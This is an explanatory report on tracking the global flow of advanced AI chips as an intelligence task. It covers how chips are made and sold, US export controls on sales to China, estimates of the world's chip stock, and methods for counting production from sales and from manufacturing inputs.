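# Tracking the Global Flow of Advanced AI Chips as a National Security Intelligence Task

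## Why frontier AI needs scarce chips, and how those chips are made and sold

AI chips, or accelerators, are processors built for the arithmetic of training and running artificial intelligence models. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs) designed by the American company Nvidia. Tracking their global flow means finding out how many leave the factories, which countries and companies receive them, and who ends up operating them. The United States has a direct interest in this information because it bars or licenses the sale of its best chips to China, and because a count of a rival's chips is one of the few outward signs of what that rival could build. Intelligence agencies have tracked uranium and missile parts for similar reasons, but AI chips, unlike those materials, are ordinary commercial goods that internet companies buy by the hundred thousand.

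### Why training takes thousands of chips

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, its parameters. Training adjusts them over and over until the model's output fits the training data, and each adjustment consists of multiplications and additions. The total number of these operations is the model's training compute. It follows from four quantities:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × share of peak achieved × time

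The manufacturer's data sheet lists peak speed in operations per second. The share of peak achieved is always below one, because processors sit idle while they wait for data from memory or other chips, and because hardware fails during long runs. A developer with too few chips can run them for longer, but only up to a point, because competitors will have overtaken a model that takes years to train. A large increase in training compute therefore requires more chips or faster ones.

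Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute whose public databases supply many of the figures in this field, estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The largest training run among its key findings, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 operations, and newer models have probably exceeded that. Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, is rated at about 2 × 10^15 operations a second in 8-bit arithmetic. A single H100 running continuously at that speed would need about 8,000 years to complete the Grok 4 training run.

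An ordinary computer's central processor can do the same calculations, but far more slowly. Much of its circuitry handles varied instructions in quick succession, whereas an accelerator has thousands of small units that apply one operation to a whole block of numbers at once. Designers have widened the speed gap by using less precise numbers. As a rough rule, halving the precision doubles a chip's throughput, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), and the common formats have shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4.

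Training a frontier model also requires fast connections between chips. The model does not fit into one chip's memory, so developers split it and its data over thousands of chips. These exchange results at every step of the training run, so one slow link delays the rest. Developers can spread a run over several sites, but this is slower and takes more engineering, so they have mostly preferred to put as many chips as possible at one site. The computing power of the largest site reached that of about 100,000 H100s in September 2024, and Epoch AI found in June 2026 that the record had been doubling every seven months.

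A buyer cut off from the newest chips can use older ones, but it will spend more on hardware and electricity for the same result and have more machines to link together. Nvidia's H100 from 2022 cost six times as much as its P100 from 2016 but does seventeen times as much computation per dollar. The B200 from 2024 does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100 from 2020.

AI chips are now used for inference, which means running finished models for users, as well as for training. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between inference and the combination of research and training, which had the larger share a year earlier. Inference may account for up to two-thirds of the whole industry's compute in 2026, according to *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), a report from the Institute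 for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. Sevilla's *Is a compute crunch coming?* found that demand for tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. A country's total chip stock is therefore a poor guide to how much compute it is using for training, though the same chips can usually do either job and an owner with an urgent need could reassign them.

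### One chip from design to data centre

Most AI chips take the same route as Nvidia's H200, a 2024 chip at the centre of the dispute over sales to China. Nvidia owns no chip factory. Its engineers produce design files that describe the chip's physical layout. A cutting-edge design takes a year or longer, according to *How AI Chips Are Made*, a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). Few other companies design AI chips at scale. AMD also designs them for sale, Google and Amazon design their own (the TPU and the Trainium), and Huawei is the leading designer in China.

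The files go to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which holds almost 90% of the world's leading-edge manufacturing capacity. TSMC prints many copies of the processor onto a wafer, a disc of very pure silicon about 30 centimetres across, and cuts the wafer into pieces called dies. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. US controls cut Huawei's access to TSMC, so it is the only large designer whose chips come from a separate manufacturing chain. Its Ascend chips made up roughly 6% of the AI chips sold in 2025.

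A processor die is useless without a fast supply of data. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) provides that data from stacks of memory dies mounted right beside the processor. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all HBM, which is the most expensive component of an AI chip, according to Epoch AI's overview. They ship the stacks to TSMC, which joins them to the processor on a shared layer of wiring to make a finished chip. TSMC's process for this, CoWoS, is the leading form of advanced packaging. Epoch AI estimates that four large chip designers spent about $53 billion on components for their chips in 2025, excluding servers, networking and buildings.

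Server assembly comes next, and it involves more companies than the earlier stages. Contract manufacturers such as Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron typically mount eight H200s on a board and fit it into a server with ordinary processors, network cards and cooling. The largest cloud companies negotiate with Nvidia directly, though a contract manufacturer often takes delivery of the chips first. Dell, Hewlett Packard Enterprise and Supermicro sell complete servers under their own names. Smaller customers tend to buy from a distributor or a reseller, who may in turn supply another reseller. Google's chips follow a much shorter path. Until 2026 Google was their only direct customer, and it took them from its partner Broadcom for its own data centres.

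These sales channels make chips harder to track. Nvidia books a sale when it delivers to its immediate customer, which, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, can be a server assembler rather than the company that will use the chips. Weeks or months then pass before the machines run in a data centre. Each resale in between adds a firm whose records the chip designer does not have.

By the end of 2025, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held around 71% of the world's AI compute, up from 63% at the start of 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the compute they use and rent the rest from cloud companies over a network. This arrangement, called remote access, works just as well across borders, so a company can train a model on chips that never enter its country.

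### Which inputs are short

All finished AI chips require leading-edge wafers, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and advanced packaging. The scarcest of the three limits total output, because spare memory, for example, can't be used without packaging. The Institute for Progress gathered evidence in March 2026 that all three were in short supply.

TSMC's chief executive said in November 2025 that demand for wafers made with its 3-nanometre process, which is used for the newest chips, was three times what the company could supply. Some customers reportedly offered double the normal price. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimated that AI would take about 60% of that process's output in 2026 and 86% in 2027, leaving less for TSMC's phone-chip customers, such as Apple and Qualcomm. All three makers of HBM memory had sold out their capacity through 2026, and Micron said it could meet only half to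 two-thirds of customers' demand. Packaging was also in short supply. Nvidia alone had booked 800,000 to 850,000 CoWoS wafers for 2026, more than half of TSMC's projected output.

Much of this evidence of scarcity comes from sellers, who have an incentive to describe their goods as sold out. Production decisions and rental prices are better evidence. Nvidia reportedly cancelled its new gaming GPUs for 2026 to save memory for AI chips, and in March it moved production capacity from the H200 to its next generation, Vera Rubin. The hourly rental price of an H200 rose from about $3.20 at the end of 2024 to about $4.00 a year later, even though chips normally get cheaper as they age.

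The shortage is of current-generation chips and the inputs needed to make them, so older chips can go unsold while it lasts. In late 2025 Nvidia held about 700,000 unsold H200s, and combined sales of H100s and H200s had fallen from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025. Buyers wanted the newer Blackwell chips instead, and Nvidia had orders for 3.6 million of those that it could not yet fill.

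IFP found only weak public evidence that selling existing H200s to China reduces supply for American buyers, but strong evidence that making new ones for China does. An H200 uses six stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), while a B200, a Blackwell chip, uses eight stacks of the same type. If the supply of stacks is fixed, 100,000 extra H200s mean 75,000 fewer B200s. Since the B200 is more than twice as fast, American buyers lose 1.7 times the processing power that Chinese buyers gain. This calculation assumes that memory makers cannot raise output, which is roughly right for 2026 but will become less accurate as new plants open. Samsung planned to increase its HBM capacity by nearly 50% by the end of 2026, mostly for the next type of HBM, while new plants at SK Hynix and Micron will not reach mass production before 2027.

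By the autumn, chip supply and spending on compute were both growing quickly. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in its third fiscal quarter, with twice the computing power of the previous quarter's shipments, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Josh You reported in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

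### H100-equivalents and the world's stock

A plain count of chips mixes very different machines, so analysts convert them to a common unit. The H100-equivalent (H100e) of a batch of chips is

H100e = number of chips × (peak speed of the chip ÷ peak speed of an H100)

where peak speed means dense 8-bit operations per second. "Dense" excludes the higher figures that vendors advertise for calculations in which the chip can skip zeros. Google's seventh TPU has about 2.3 times the peak speed of an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100e. For chips without 8-bit arithmetic, Epoch AI falls back on their 16-bit speed.

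The H100e is based on rated speed, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the database behind most public totals, describes it as an imperfect proxy. Memory, connections and software all affect how much of the rated speed a user gets. The H20, which Nvidia designed for China to stay under the US limits, counts as only about 0.15 H100e. Yet its memory is larger and faster than the H100's, and memory speed often determines how quickly a chip can serve a language model's answers. A stock of H20s is therefore weak for training but much better for inference than its H100e total suggests. Relying on rated speed also distorts growth rates. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold on an index that includes memory and the links between chips. Rated 8-bit compute grew only 2.6-fold over the same year.

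The five largest designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei) had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by the end of 2025. Nvidia accounted for about half of the chips and over 66% of their computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's stock above 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026. These figures are estimates based on company accounts, analysts and press reports. In most of the sales database's 90% confidence intervals, the upper bound is about twice the lower. The figures cover chips delivered to customers, whether or not they have been switched on, and exclude unsold inventory.

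Two published growth rates measure different things. According to Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, the total stock grew about 3.3-fold a year from 2022, doubling every seven months. The amount added each quarter surged roughly sixfold in 2023 but has grown more slowly since 2024, at about 2.5-fold a year, or a doubling every nine months, according to newer figures from Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. There are hints of a further slowdown, but Epoch AI considers them statistically insignificant and possibly a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips appear in its accounts. At the older, faster rate, the stock of 15 million in January 2026 would approach 50 million a year later. That extrapolation is probably high, but any total more than a few months old is well out of date.

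The stock is also unevenly spread. About 72% of the computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself.

### What the export rules allow

The United States first broadly restricted exports of advanced AI chips in October 2022. Nvidia responded with slower chips for China, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs these controls, tightened the limits in 2023 to cover them. In January 2025 the government introduced a plan to require licenses for sales almost everywhere, but the Trump administration dropped it in May. The government also extended the controls to Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025, then partly eased that restriction later that year.

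The larger change came in December 2025, when President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China. BIS put this into a rule on 13 January 2026, replacing a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review of licences for chips up to the level of the H200 and AMD's MI325X. Tang and Tran (2026) set out the conditions in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*. The seller must certify that the exports will not materially delay American orders or take factory capacity from American users, and must identify downstream and remote users. Total shipments to China may not exceed half of those to US users. The chips pass through a testing laboratory in the United States on the way, which lets the government collect a 25% tariff. IFP calculated that the cap could allow between 787,000 and one million H200s. One million would be more than twice the number of comparable chips that Chinese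 factories were likely to make in 2026, with about four times their total computing power.

Ten months later BIS moved in the opposite direction with an interim final rule, a rule that takes effect before the agency has settled its last details. It came into force on 19 November 2026 and for the first time reached Chinese companies that rent chips abroad. The rule requires a licence for chips in data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary. It also requires licences for five countries where BIS sees a risk of diversion, meaning the movement of chips to an unauthorised place or user, and makes it harder for unapproved chip designers to use foreign factories. Shipments already on their way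 have until 21 December to finish, and data centres have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence or cut off access, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary of that firm's work. On 23 November the Commerce Department also added Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company under investigation for supplying US compute to Chinese customers, and six other Southeast Asian entities to its Entity List of restricted parties, according to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*.

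In early December 2026 the position was as follows.

| Transaction | Status under US rules |
|---|---|
| Chips above the H200 class, such as Blackwell and Rubin, to China | In effect banned; BIS presumes refusal |
| H200-class chips to China | Licence, case by case, under the January conditions |
| Controlled chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand | Licence, with an exclusion for qualifying buyers with US headquarters |
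| Controlled chips to Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and other countries on older control lists | Licence |
| Controlled chips in data centres that provide "significant" compute to Chinese-headquartered companies | Licence |
| Controlled chips to most US allies | No licence, unless the buyer's headquarters are in an embargoed country |

Chinese buyers need permission from Beijing as well as Washington. Beijing wants its companies to depend on domestic chips, and Tang and Tran cite reports that it approves imports selectively, sometimes on condition that the buyer also takes Chinese chips in a "70:30" ratio. Officials have reportedly warned companies against using foreign chips unless strictly necessary. In early March 2026, after making about 250,000 H200s for China, Nvidia stopped producing them while it waited for Chinese import approvals. It announced a restart later that month.

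It is hard to say how many H200s have reached China. By May 2026, BIS had approved licences for more than 879,000 of the 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips requested, but the records, which a House committee released in November, are labelled "Approved, not shipped" (EconoTimes, 2026, *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China*). In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that only a very small quantity had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). By late November, Reuters was reporting that some 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, and that several big Chinese internet companies had about 10,000 each (cited in Crawford, 2026, *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?*). US export law treats Hong Kong as part of China.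 If Kessler and Reuters are both right, either several hundred thousand chips entered Hong Kong between July and November, or they were already there without BIS knowing.

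## What a government needs to know about the chips

In the dispute over H200s in Hong Kong, four numbers are easy to confuse: how many chips BIS licensed, how many crossed the border, how many are in storage and how many are running in a Chinese data centre. An intelligence service would assess each separately, because the evidence differs, and would say how good that evidence is. US analysts usually state the likelihood of a judgement separately from their confidence in its sources, since a precise estimate can rest on one doubtful document.

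### Six questions and their current answers

The public evidence in late 2026 supports the following answers.

1. How many chips of each type do the factories make? About 20 million in all by the end of 2025, with moderate confidence. The split by type is less certain, because Nvidia regularly publishes its revenue but not its unit sales of each model.
2. Who buys them? Mostly the five big American cloud companies. Confidence is fairly high for these giants and much lower for small buyers.
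3. Where do they run? Mostly in the United States, but public data omit most individual sites. The Federal Reserve (2026) estimated that the AI supercomputers in Epoch AI's data made up only 10 to 20% of the world's capacity, and it treated the Chinese figures as a lower bound.
4. Who uses them, and for what? Companies seldom disclose how they divide their compute among customers, or between training and inference. Confidence is low, especially for rented chips.
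5. What can a rival make for itself? Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, an index of its research, puts Huawei's 2026 output at less than 4% of Nvidia's in computing power. The share could fall to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory. That condition makes the later figure much less certain.
6. Which suppliers could fail or be cut off? Besides TSMC and the three memory makers, Japan stands out, with roughly 90% of the world's silicon wafers according to the Observer Research Foundation's *The Global Microchip Conflict*. Confidence is high about such large concentrations and lower about the gases, minerals and small parts further up the chain.

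Smuggling affects the answers to several of these questions, and an estimate of it is of little use without a unit and a range. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. *No Red Flags*, a SemiAnalysis article (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), reports that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up there. Comparing the two figures requires knowing which chips make up the 1.5 gigawatts, because newer chips do far more computation per watt.

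### How good an answer has to be

An export-control officer needs to track individual chips. The serial numbers in one server and the name of its operator might support a prosecution, but a national total would not, even if it were accurate to 1%. The information also has to arrive before the goods leave, or at least before the first buyer resells them. *To Win the AI Race, Bolster Export Control Enforcement with Intelligence* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, criticises the United States for mostly punishing violations after the fact. It argues that permitting some sales makes continuous monitoring more important, because someone must then check that the chips stay with approved users. The full version in Lawfare proposes seating intelligence analysts beside BIS staff to map smuggling routes and expose shell companies.

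The most harmful mistake in enforcement is missing a diversion, because the government rarely gets the chips back. A false alarm does less harm, but false alarms are far more common. Suppose smugglers are behind one shipment in a hundred, and a screening test catches 90% of those while wrongly flagging 5% of honest shipments. Out of 10,000 shipments, the test would flag 90 diverted ones and 495 honest ones, so about 85% of its alarms would be false. That rate is tolerable if an alarm leads to a phone call, but not if it delays a server for a month.

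To judge a rival's capability, a government needs a good estimate of the rival's total chips, and individual chips hardly matter. The tolerable error grows with the size of training runs. GPT-4 took about 25,000 GPUs to train, and a single frontier model could take millions by 2030, according to *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a report from the think tank CSIS. An analyst who overlooked 100,000 chips in 2023 would have missed enough for four runs the size of GPT-4's, but the same number would be only 5% of a run that used two million chips.

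Errors that all run in the same direction are the most harmful. If every source misses hidden chips, adding more sources makes the estimate look firmer without making it more accurate. An underestimate leaves a government open to surprise, while an overestimate can lead it to rush its own development or impose controls it does not need. After models from the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in early 2025, The Cipher Brief's *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the DeepSeek Surprise* argued that most intelligence resources still went to traditional threats. SCSP's *Memo to the President for Intelligence* (2025) called for regular "net assessments" comparing American and foreign technology, with a yearly briefing to Congress. The world's stock of chips is growing so fast that a yearly count is too infrequent unless analysts project it forward.

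An international agreement to limit AI development would need the most complete count of chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest locating the chips at one point in time, through declarations and inspections or by monitoring factories, and then tracking them. They prefer this to searching for secret data centres, which may be hard to find. Developers can link many sites into one training run, so inspectors might have to watch sites with as few as 5,000 chips.

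Even a 1% gap in such a count would be serious. One per cent of the world's stock in January 2026 was about 150,000 H100e, which could repeat the Grok 4 training run in about seven weeks at 40% of peak speed. The most dangerous error is therefore leaving chips out of the first declaration, since later inspections of declared chips would not reveal them. A false accusation could be nearly as damaging, because it might end the agreement. Inspectors would also have to notice a violation within weeks, before a secret run could finish.

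### Warning of a supply shock

An analyst watching for supply disruption can be 30% wrong about chip production and still give a useful warning. Overlooking an input with only one source is a much worse error, because losing that input could halt the whole supply chain. For each input, the analyst needs to know how many firms supply it, how many weeks of stock buyers hold and how long buyers would take to approve a replacement. AEI's *No Gas, No Chips* (2026) calls American self-sufficiency unrealistic and recommends mineral reserves and second suppliers approved in advance. Both take time to arrange, so the warning has to come before the first missed delivery. A false alarm could lead a government to buy a reserve it doesn't need, but that costs much less than a stopped industry.

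Ordinary trade statistics are poor at finding these dependencies, because they record only the last border a product crossed. Baldwin, Freeman and Theodorakopoulos (2023), in *Hidden Exposure*, found that American reliance on foreign suppliers, and on China above all, is much larger than conventional trade data suggest. They used input-output tables, which record what each industry in each country buys from every other. Dividing each purchase by the buyer's output gives a matrix A, the direct inputs per dollar of product. Multiplying A by itself gives the inputs that the suppliers bought, and so on back up the chain:

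total requirements = I + A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹

Here I is the identity matrix, which represents the final product itself. Suppose a carmaker spends 1% of a car's value on chips and 10% on electronics, and electronics makers spend 20% of their product's value on chips. The carmaker's direct dependence on chips is 1%, but its total dependence is 3%.

Daniel Carey of Epoch AI traced chips through such tables in an October 2026 study, *China is more exposed to semiconductor supply-chain disruptions than the US*. Carey modelled a shock to supply from Taiwan and a break in trade between economies (decoupling), and estimated that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States. A likely reason is that China assembles much of the world's electronics and so needs a great many chips, many of them for goods it exports.

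RAND's *Supply Chain Interdependence and Geopolitical Vulnerability* argues that the countries best able to withstand a loss of Taiwanese chips have the upper hand in a crisis, and that an American advantage could help deter China. But even with a ratio of 2.7, both sides could suffer enormous losses. Participants in RAND's tabletop exercise with US officials and companies generally found no good short-term response. Bloomberg Economics estimated that a US-China war over Taiwan would cost about $10.6 trillion in its first year, or 9.6% of world output (Insurance Journal, 2026).

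The ratio also covers semiconductors in general. For the newest AI chips the order may well be reversed, since American companies buy most of them and US rules already deny them to China. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* describes American leadership in AI as dependent on Taiwan's suppliers. Input-output tables can't settle the matter because they group AI chips with phone chips and much else in one broad industry. They also tend to be several years old. The Columbian's *Xi, Biden and the $10 Trillion Cost of War Over Taiwan* reports that an earlier Bloomberg estimate used data for 2018, which was before the AI boom. The tables also measure inputs by price, which understates the importance of a cheap chip that a car can't be finished without.

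Other supply shocks would hit the United States harder. The University of Virginia's *Microelectronics Supply Chain Analysis* found the country disproportionately exposed to exporters of processed inputs, especially China, Britain, Germany and the rest of the European Union. The share of inputs bought from China understates American dependence on it. According to Ruberry (2026), in *New report shows US chip industry’s reliance on China*, American chipmakers buy only a little over 5% of their equipment and materials from China, but China has some 90% of the rare earths that chipmaking requires.

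### Easier to track than software, harder than uranium

AI chips are easier to track than trained models, which a thief can copy in hours while the owner still has the original. A chip can be in only one place at a time, and TSMC makes almost all of the best ones. Each chip has a serial number, and buyers insure it and enter it in their accounts because it costs tens of thousands of dollars. Large numbers of chips are also hard to hide because they use so much electricity. A hundred thousand H100s draw roughly 150 megawatts, including cooling and networking, which usually requires a new substation and an agreement with the power company.

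Nuclear material is in most respects easier to control than AI chips. Few organisations have a lawful reason to hold plutonium or highly enriched uranium, governments license nearly all of them, and detectors can pick up the radiation. Companies sell AI chips by the million to thousands of lawful customers, and a server with eight of them fits on a pallet and looks much like any other server. A government also learns less about who uses the chips from knowing who holds them, because companies rent chips and use them over a network, which is impossible with plutonium.

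Losing track of some chips is less dangerous than losing track of some plutonium, for two reasons. A few kilograms of plutonium are enough for a weapon, but a frontier model takes at least tens of thousands of chips, so a small leak matters less. Chips also go out of date, so a shipment that inspectors missed in 2020 adds little to what a rival can do today, while plutonium lost in 1970 is as dangerous as ever. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) uses the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties as models for a system that could halt large training runs. The chemical treaty is the closer match, since it covers substances with ordinary industrial uses. The paper also proposes a global register of compute and checks on buyers.

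### What different governments need to find out

A government can find out most about its own companies and about activity on its own territory, and the two can differ greatly. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the AI supply chain into 137 elements. Companies headquartered in Switzerland supply nine of them, but only one of the nine is linked to production on Swiss territory. The pattern is reversed in Vietnam, whose companies supply one element while four are linked to production on its territory.

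The United States gets its best information about the chips from its own companies. It can demand sales records from Nvidia, but TSMC makes most of the chips in Taiwan, and many then go into servers in other countries. It has the most trouble learning who ends up using the chips and what China produces.

Beijing can ask Chinese factories directly how many chips they make. It is less sure how long foreign memory and chipmaking tools will remain available, and what Washington will permit next. It also wants to know which Chinese companies use foreign chips against official advice, but those companies have some reason not to disclose it.

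Taiwan is well placed to count production, but it also needs to know who will end up with the chips from each order, since a front company can pass them to a banned customer. Taiwan also has an interest in measuring how much other countries depend on its factories, because that dependence gives them a reason to protect Taiwan.

Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates host data centres full of chips that they neither design nor make, often for foreign owners. They mainly need to know who rents the machines. In May 2025 the Trump administration dropped a US plan that would have made data centre operators track their advanced chips and report on them regularly, according to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs*. The November 2026 rule gives hosts a narrower but more urgent reason to find out who their tenants are, because a data centre that serves Chinese companies may now need an American licence.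 Host governments have mixed motives, because finding diversion protects their future supply of chips but can also drive away tenants and investors.

### Sources and blind spots

| Question | Best sources | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Output of each chip type | Company accounts; orders for packaging and memory | Few published unit sales |
| Buyers | Sales records; cloud companies' spending | Resellers and server assemblers that stand between maker and owner |
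| Location | Customs records; satellite images; power permits | Small sites; most sites in China |
| Users and uses | Cloud companies' customer records; informants | Rented chips and shell companies |
| A rival's own production | Imports of tools and memory; dismantled chips | Stockpiled parts; the share of chips that work |
| Suppliers at risk | Input-output tables; surveys of chipmakers | Small suppliers far up the chain |

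## Counting how many chips are made

Outsiders can estimate AI chip production from sales, by dividing chip designers' revenue by the price of a chip, or from manufacturing, by working out how many chips the factories' wafers, packaging and memory would yield. The two estimates are prone to different errors, so a large gap between them means that an assumption is wrong or that chips or parts have gone somewhere unexpected.

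### Counting from sales

The sales method applies one formula to each chip model in each quarter:

chips sold = AI chip revenue × the model's share of that revenue ÷ average price

Nvidia reports its data-centre revenue every quarter and separates computing products from networking equipment. Computing products brought in $102.3 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025. In the method notes to its sales database, Epoch AI treats 95 to 99% of computing revenue as hardware and the rest as software and cloud services.

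Estimating a chip model's share of revenue takes more judgement and relies mostly on hints from Nvidia's executives when they present results. They put Blackwell sales at $11 billion in the quarter to January 2025, about a third of data-centre revenue. A quarter later, they put Blackwell's share of computing revenue at nearly 70%.

Price is the least certain term because large customers negotiate their own prices. Epoch AI derives price ranges from press reports, analysts' estimates and remarks by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. For an H100 or H200 sold in 2024, it uses $25,000 to $32,000. Nvidia also sells some chips inside complete servers, which raises its revenue per chip.

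For example, Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20 chips in the spring of 2025 at somewhere between $10,000 and $13,000 each, so it sold between 354,000 and 460,000 chips. Any error in the price causes an error in the count.

Counting Google's TPUs takes the extra step of estimating their price, because Google buys them from Broadcom and neither company publishes what they sell for. Epoch AI attributes about $12 billion of Broadcom's 2025 revenue to TPUs. It estimates that the components of the seventh-generation TPU cost roughly $5,000 and assumes that Broadcom keeps about 60% of the selling price as gross profit, which gives a price of about $12,000. One research firm estimated $8,000, and at that price the same revenue would represent about 50% more chips.

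### Dies, packages and Nvidia's own totals

In late 2025 Huang disclosed that Nvidia had shipped 4 million Hopper GPUs (the H100 generation) and 6 million Blackwell GPUs through October, excluding China. Only the Blackwell figure counts each chip as two GPUs, as noted in the small print on Huang's slide, because each Blackwell package contains two processor dies. Nvidia had therefore shipped 3 million Blackwell packages. An analyst who missed the small print would have overestimated the total by more than 6 million H100e, about 40% of the world's estimated stock in January 2026. Nvidia also changed the unit for its Rubin rack, which it announced in 2025 as the NVL144, counting dies, and renamed the NVL72 in 2026, counting packages.

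| Generation | Nvidia's disclosure (packages) | Epoch AI's sales model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 4 million | 4.3 million | +8% |
| Blackwell | 3 million | 2.54 million | −15% |

Rounding could explain the Hopper difference but not the Blackwell one, because 2.54 million packages contain about 5.1 million dies, which Huang is unlikely to have rounded up to six million. Epoch AI suspects that its Blackwell prices are too high or that it credited some Blackwell revenue to Hopper. The Hopper and Blackwell errors nearly cancel in the total number of chips, but less so in total computing power, because a Blackwell chip is more than twice as powerful as a Hopper chip.

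The Hopper result is also a weaker test than it looks. Epoch AI took Huang's disclosure into account when it set its Hopper prices, so the model was partly fitted to the disclosure it was tested against.

Amazon does not report quarterly revenue for its Trainium chips separately, and Epoch AI's first estimate of their number was much too high. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) put the stock of Trainium2 chips at 2 to 3 million at the end of 2025. Epoch AI had estimated from satellite data and company statements that two sites built for Anthropic held 1.3 million, and guessed that this was about half of the total. In February 2026 Amazon disclosed that it had 1.4 million. Morgan Stanley came closer with its forecast of 1.1 to 1.4 million for 2025 production, which it based on TSMC's packaging capacity, but Epoch AI had seen that forecast and thought it too low.

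### Counting from inputs

Morgan Stanley's forecast is an example of counting from inputs. The full calculation begins with the number of dies that fit on a wafer. The processor die of an H100 or H200 has an area of 814 mm², and the wafer is 300 mm across. A common approximation is

dies per wafer = π(d ÷ 2)² ÷ A − πd ÷ √(2A)

where d is the wafer's diameter and A the area of the die. The first part divides the area of the wafer by that of the die, which gives 86.8. The second part subtracts 23.4 for the incomplete dies around the rim. About 63 candidates remain.

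Some of the candidate dies do not work. Defects occur more or less at random, so a large die is more likely to contain one, and the share of good dies (the yield) drops exponentially as area grows. In its September 2026 study of Huawei, Epoch AI calculates that a process with a 70% yield on a 137 mm² phone chip would have a yield of only 12% on an 800 mm² die. TSMC's processes produce far fewer defects. Epoch AI assumes yields of 50 to 85% for TSMC's advanced processes, and at 70% the 63 candidates would include 44 good dies.

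Each die then needs a place on a packaging wafer and a set of memory stacks. Suppose that a designer of H200s has the inputs below for one quarter, that 28 packages fit on a packaging wafer, and that 97% of packages work. The quantities are invented, but analysts use this kind of arithmetic. When a package fails, its die and memory are lost too, so the 97% applies to all three rows.

| Input | Supply | Calculation | Chips it could support |
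|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 10,000 wafers | 10,000 × 63 × 0.70 × 0.97 | 428,000 |
| Packaging | 12,000 wafers | 12,000 × 28 × 0.97 | 326,000 |
| HBM | 1.8 million stacks | 1.8 million ÷ 6 × 0.97 | 291,000 |

The designer can finish 291,000 chips before memory runs out. Another 141,000 good dies have no memory to go with them, and buying more logic wafers would only add to that surplus.

The input that most limits chip production changes from year to year. According to Epoch AI's components database, Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon together used 98% of TSMC's CoWoS packaging in the last quarter of 2024 and 99% in the first quarter of 2025. TSMC then expanded its packaging lines, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) became the limit. The four designers took 97% of the world's HBM in the last quarter of 2025. They used only about 10% of TSMC's advanced logic output that year, so an analyst who counted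 logic wafers alone would have greatly overestimated how many chips could be made.

The supply figures are estimates too. TSMC publishes its revenue from each manufacturing process, and Epoch AI divides this by an estimated price per wafer to get the number of wafers. TSMC earned $8 billion from its 3-nanometre process in the last quarter of 2025, which at $20,000 a wafer implies 400,000 wafers. SemiAnalysis put the number at 385,000. TSMC does not disclose packaging capacity, so Epoch AI draws a straight line between analysts' year-end figures. These rose from 35,000–40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 to 65,000–75,000 a year later. To estimate total HBM sales, Epoch AI divides one supplier's sales by that supplier's estimated market share.

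### Comparing the two counts

Epoch AI checks its sales figures against supply by calculating how much packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) those chips must have used. If that amount exceeds what the factories could supply, the sales count is too high. For 2025 as a whole, Epoch AI puts the chance of such an excess at about zero for packaging and 5% for HBM.

This test catches only large overcounts. The four designers' estimated share of CoWoS capacity in 2025 was 87%, so Epoch AI could have overstated their sales by up to 15% without exceeding that capacity. The test would miss any undercount, because the missing chips would look like spare capacity or purchases by someone else.

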